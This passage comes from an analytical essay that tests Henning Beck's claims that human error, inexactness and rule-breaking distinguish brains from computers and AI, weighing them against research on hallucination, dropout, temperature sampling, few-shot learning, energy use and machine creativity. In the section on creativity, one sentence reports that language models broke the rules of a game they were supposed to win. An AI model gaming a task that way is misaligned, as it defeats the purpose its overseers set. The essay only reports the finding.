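None of these experiments tested whether a ringing phone makes people more creative. Unlike a daydream on a walk, a message draws attention to itself and usually arrives while the person is trying to concentrate. Beck's advice takes this difference into account. He told TÜV NORD that he recommends two hours of work without a smartphone because, when a phone rings every ten minutes, the brain can no longer tell whether the work or the phone is more important. In the 2025 interview with Zinn, he said that people need time free from distractions to organise their thoughts, and that creative moments almost always happen away from screens.

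This advice fits a narrow version of his claim, that it helps to work on a problem without interruption and then do something easy while your thoughts drift. It is much harder to reconcile with the introduction, where he praises phone distractions. If the narrow version is right, someone who checks their phone throughout the two hours will have less of the problem in mind to daydream about, and someone who checks it during the walk may not daydream at all.

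## Does error separate human thought from computers and AI?

Lost detail and a wandering mind may help people think, but they set people apart from machines only if machines have nothing similar. Beck claims that computers make no errors unless they crash, that they follow rules whereas people can change them, and that they learn things without understanding them. He also says they need huge numbers of examples where a toddler needs one, and huge amounts of electricity where a brain needs 20 watts. Only the claim about crashing is directly about error, so most of these claims could be true even if error had nothing to do with the difference between people and machines.

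### How Beck's position has changed

Beck told TÜV NORD in 2016 that creativity meant breaking rules and that this excluded computers "by definition". He also said that computers were as dumb as they had been a hundred years earlier, only faster. But he thought the gap between brains and machines in learning might close. If researchers understood the shortcuts brains use to take in new knowledge, he said, they could improve machines at once.

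In the book, Beck is less open to that possibility. He uses biology to dismiss the fear that computers will surpass people intellectually within a few decades. He expects the world's great ideas to keep coming from brains, but he doesn't go as far as the 100-year forecast in his publisher's blurb.

In an undated interview with Munich Re, Beck granted that a machine more intelligent than a human is conceivable in theory, but said that the technology at the time could only recognize patterns. By October 2025 he saw a role for AI in creativity, telling Zinn that it can handle the "easy problem" of creativity, such as producing 20 marketing slogans or ten design drafts. He thinks AI can't take over the "hard problem", which is questioning products, processes and business models.

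*Henning Beck und KI*, by the consultant Alex Januschewsky (2026), discusses an interview Beck gave before a talk in Vienna on 18 November 2026. His most recent position, given there, is even more relaxed: he doesn't care whether an idea comes from a person, a machine or both, as long as someone has thought it through well. He thinks AI makes intelligent action easy to obtain, so questioning and creativity are the skills that remain scarce.

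This is a considerable retreat from 2016. Writing a slogan rarely breaks a rule, so if it counts as even the easy part of creativity, Beck has abandoned the definition that excluded computers. But he doesn't seem to have dropped the older claims. In Digital X's *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz*, the organisers of a talk he was due to give in March 2026 promised that he would explain "why a toddler beats every deep learning algorithm" and how neurological errors improve thinking.

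### Errors without a crash

When a computer goes wrong, a crash is one of the better outcomes, because somebody notices. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions without crashing.

Beck's claim is more plausible if he means that a machine carries out its instructions exactly, so any mistake is the fault of whoever wrote them. Alan Turing answered this version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from examples will sometimes reach false conclusions, as people do. The distinction also applies to brains, since the nerve cells of someone who wrongly answers 5,000 in Beck's addition test have obeyed the laws of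 chemistry throughout.

Language models, which answer questions by predicting text, often make errors of conclusion. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors partly to the way developers test models. A guess might score a point but "I don't know" never does, so developers who choose models by their scores end up with models that guess.

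These wrong dates are no more useful than the 5,000 in Beck's test. But they are errors, and the model did not crash.

### Randomness that engineers add on purpose

Engineers have been making neural networks less exact on purpose for years, because the networks work better that way. This counts against the view that only brains gain from being inexact, which Beck could still hold even if he accepted the points above.

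Suppose that many of the cats in a set of training pictures are sitting on the same sofa. A network might come to rely on a few units that respond to the sofa, and then miss a cat in a garden. In dropout, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced in 2012, the training procedure switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, and picks a new selection for the next batch of pictures. Since any unit may be missing at any moment, the network does better if it spreads its evidence over ears, whiskers and fur. Once training is over, all the units stay on. (Developers of large language models often leave dropout out, because with so much text to learn from, a model is less likely to fixate on single examples.)

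Sampling adds randomness when a language model writes. Januschewsky describes it as the step that selects one of several likely next words, which is why the same question doesn't always get the same answer. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 60 percent, "cat" 30 percent and "heron" 10 percent, a program draws one of the words at random according to those odds. Developers can change the odds with a number *T*, the temperature. The program raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 2, the chance of "heron" rises from 10 to 19 percent. At *T* = 0.5 it falls to 2 percent, and as *T* approaches zero the program always picks "dog".

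Ari Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) that always picking the most likely word made the language models of the time produce dull text that repeated itself in loops.

Januschewsky sees varying answers as a problem for businesses that developers want to solve, not as an essential feature of the technology. Developers can turn the variation down, and a company that wants every customer to hear the same refund policy should do so. But an advertising agency that asks for 20 slogans would not want the same one 20 times.

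Dropout and sampling give some support to Beck's idea that a system can work better when it is a little unreliable. They also show that this doesn't separate brains from machines. But they help only because engineers choose where to add randomness and how much to use, and neither technique relies on errors in arithmetic.

### The toddler and the smoke detector

In the introduction, Beck lists things his two-year-old neighbour can do that he says no computer of the day could manage in finite time. The boy can recognise his mother's face in a crowd, for example. This was a poor example even in 2017, because researchers at Facebook had reported three years earlier that their system could match faces in photographs about as well as people.

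The smoke detector, which the boy could name after seeing only one, is a better example. But a two-year-old has already spent two years looking at things, and Beck compares him with a network that starts from nothing. A fairer comparison would give one example of something new to a system that has already learned a good deal.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, describes a computer program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example. It appeared the year before Beck spoke to TÜV NORD. The researchers showed people and the program one character from an unfamiliar alphabet, then asked them to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. People were wrong 4.5 percent of the time and the program 3.3 percent. The program was not a general learner, because the researchers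 had built in knowledge of how pen strokes combine.

Machines have become better at using new words. Beck told Munich Re that people can use a new word such as "Brexit" after hearing it once, because they understand the idea behind it, and that computer systems could not. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with invented words in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave their model GPT-3 one definition of each word, along with examples of the same task done with other invented words. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about an excited little sister doing farduddles after being told that a "farduddle" meant jumping up and down very fast.

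Models that work with pictures have had more trouble. Sivan Doveh and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, found that such models were often bad at finding a particular object, such as someone's own dog, in a new picture after seeing it in a few others. Most toddlers would have no difficulty picking out their own dog. Extra training on videos that followed one object through many scenes helped, but the researchers also had to replace names such as "tiger" with invented ones, because the models otherwise relied on what they had already learned about tigers instead of the examples.

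Beck also overestimates the toddler's memory. He asked TÜV NORD how the brain makes a connection "that it never ever forgets", although the book he was about to publish has a chapter in praise of forgetting. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson tested children about the same age as his neighbour in *Fast Mapping but Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants* (2008). When asked for an object by an unfamiliar name, the children were very good at choosing the one they had no name for. Five minutes later, most had forgotten the connection, unless an adult had held the object up and named it directly. A language model has a similar weakness for a different reason. A new word in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the model no longer has the word in the next conversation unless someone saves it.

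Beck is right about the total amount of experience, though. The researchers who organise the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and taste things, so counting only words somewhat understates their experience, but much of the gap is surely real. Beck hasn't shown that this advantage comes from children's errors. It might come from what they are born with, or from adults who point at things and name them.

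### Twenty watts

Beck's energy argument has a similar problem. He told Munich Re that a brain does all its thinking on 20 watts, while AI needs whole data centres to learn to recognise a penguin from 10 million images. He conflates the energy needed to train a network with the energy needed to use it. Once a network is trained, a phone can use it to recognise a penguin on battery power.

Training a model takes a lot of energy. Meta reports about 31 million hours of chip time for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At the chips' maximum power, that is nearly 22 gigawatt-hours, enough to run some 6,000 brains for 20 years each. But millions of people can then use the same model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimate that the median text prompt to the company's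 Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. For a paragraph that would take someone ten minutes to write, the model may well use less energy than the writer's brain, though long tasks use far more than the median prompt.

Brains could use so little energy partly because they are inexact, since a precise signal takes more energy than a rough one. This would be a good argument for Beck, but he doesn't make it. Engineers save energy in much the same way by rounding the weights of a trained neural network, for example from 16 bits to 4, usually with only a small loss of accuracy.

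### Learning and understanding

Beck's claim that computers learn but don't understand has become central to his work. Nextory, an e-book and audiobook subscription service, describes his later book *Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen* ("the new learning means understanding") as being about the true strength of human thinking. He told TÜV NORD that no computer can understand that cats are living beings or that time can't run backwards, and he told Munich Re that a chess computer doesn't know what a king is, or that chess is a game.

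Unlike a chess program, a language model can explain what a king does, why chess is a game and why a grandfather might let a child win. Beck describes understanding as the ability to relate an idea to other things, and by that description models now understand a good deal. He could reply that they only produce the right words and have no inner grasp of them. He may be right, but then no answer from a model could be evidence against his view.

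A more useful criticism is that AI models' understanding is uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Both are failures to recognise what matters, which is close to what Beck means by not understanding.

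### Creativity inside the rules

Beck told TÜV NORD that only people can invent a new form of chess. Cameron Browne's program Ludi had invented a board game nine years earlier. Ludi recombined the rules of existing games and changed some at random, then played the resulting games against itself and scored them on measures such as how often they ended in a draw. One of the games, Yavalath, went on sale. Players win by getting four pieces in a row but lose if they get three in a row first. Researchers have also reported that language models broke the rules of a game they were supposed to win.

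If Beck insists that Ludi was only following Browne's rules for changing rules, then nothing a program does could count as creative, and his claim can't be tested. Rule-breaking is also a poor measure of creativity in people, since someone who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule of chess without doing anything creative. Psychologists more often define a creative product as one that is original and useful, and they can test what machines produce against that definition.

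*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026), one of the largest comparisons so far, mainly tests originality. It compared models with 100,000 people who had to name ten words as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better on average than any of the models. GPT-4's score also rose with its temperature, which fits the idea that looseness helps. But a program that picked words from a dictionary at random would probably do well too, and the models are now old.

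An idea's usefulness takes longer to judge. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang followed up an earlier study in which experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. This time, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea from either a person or the model. When reviewers saw the results, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. The study used an older model, and AI has since produced ideas that hold up very well.

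A mathematical result from December 2026 is a good example. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis, and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator *T* on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space *H* has a closed subspace *M*, other than {0} and *H* itself, with *T*(*M*) ⊆ *M*. Roughly, a bounded linear operator is a transformation that keeps straight lines straight and never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor.

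The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. Anthropic's model Claude proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

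The proof breaks no rule of mathematics, and it would be worthless if it did, so it is not creative by Beck's 2016 definition. Neither is the work of Per Enflo and Charles Read, who in the 1970s and 1980s built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. Beck might say that Enflo and Read overturned an expectation, which is a kind of rule, but then Claude's counterexample is creative too. Either way, exactness did not prevent a new idea here, and it allowed others to check that the idea was right.

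Epoch AI's results suggest the opposite. In its research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Beck's praise of trial and error applies here, because a good researcher would have seen that the first attempt was inadequate and tried something else. The two findings are compatible because the mathematical problem came with a precise question and a strict test of any answer, whereas in much research people have to decide for themselves what to ask and when an answer is good enough.

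### Choosing the problem

Some evidence related to Beck's "hard problem" suggests that choosing a problem and solving it are different abilities. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked 31 art students to arrange some objects from a table and draw them. All the students could draw, but they differed in how they worked out what to draw. Those who handled more of the objects and examined them more closely before starting drew pictures that experts judged more original.

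In the invariant subspace case, mathematicians had chosen the problem long before Claude existed. In Inge Hüsgen's interview for hpd, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen*, the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg thinks that machines can't become truly autonomous unless they are anchored in a real and social environment. This is a better candidate for a human strength than error is. Researchers could test it by giving managers and models the records of the same struggling companies, asking which assumption each company should give up, and checking a few years later who had chosen better.

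Beck's test is a computer that makes mistakes, then tires of chess and plays World of Warcraft. Language models already make mistakes, and boredom may also be possible. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to build it into neural networks by rewarding a program for learning to predict its surroundings better. Once the program has nothing more to learn in one place, it stops earning rewards there and does better to go elsewhere.

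Simpler versions of the idea reward a program whenever its predictions fail. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in a virtual maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). When they put a television on the wall and let the program change the channel, it explored the maze much more slowly, because it could never predict what would come on next. Unpredictability alone isn't a good reason to turn from a task, and a chess computer that switched to World of Warcraft might be doing so for no better reason.
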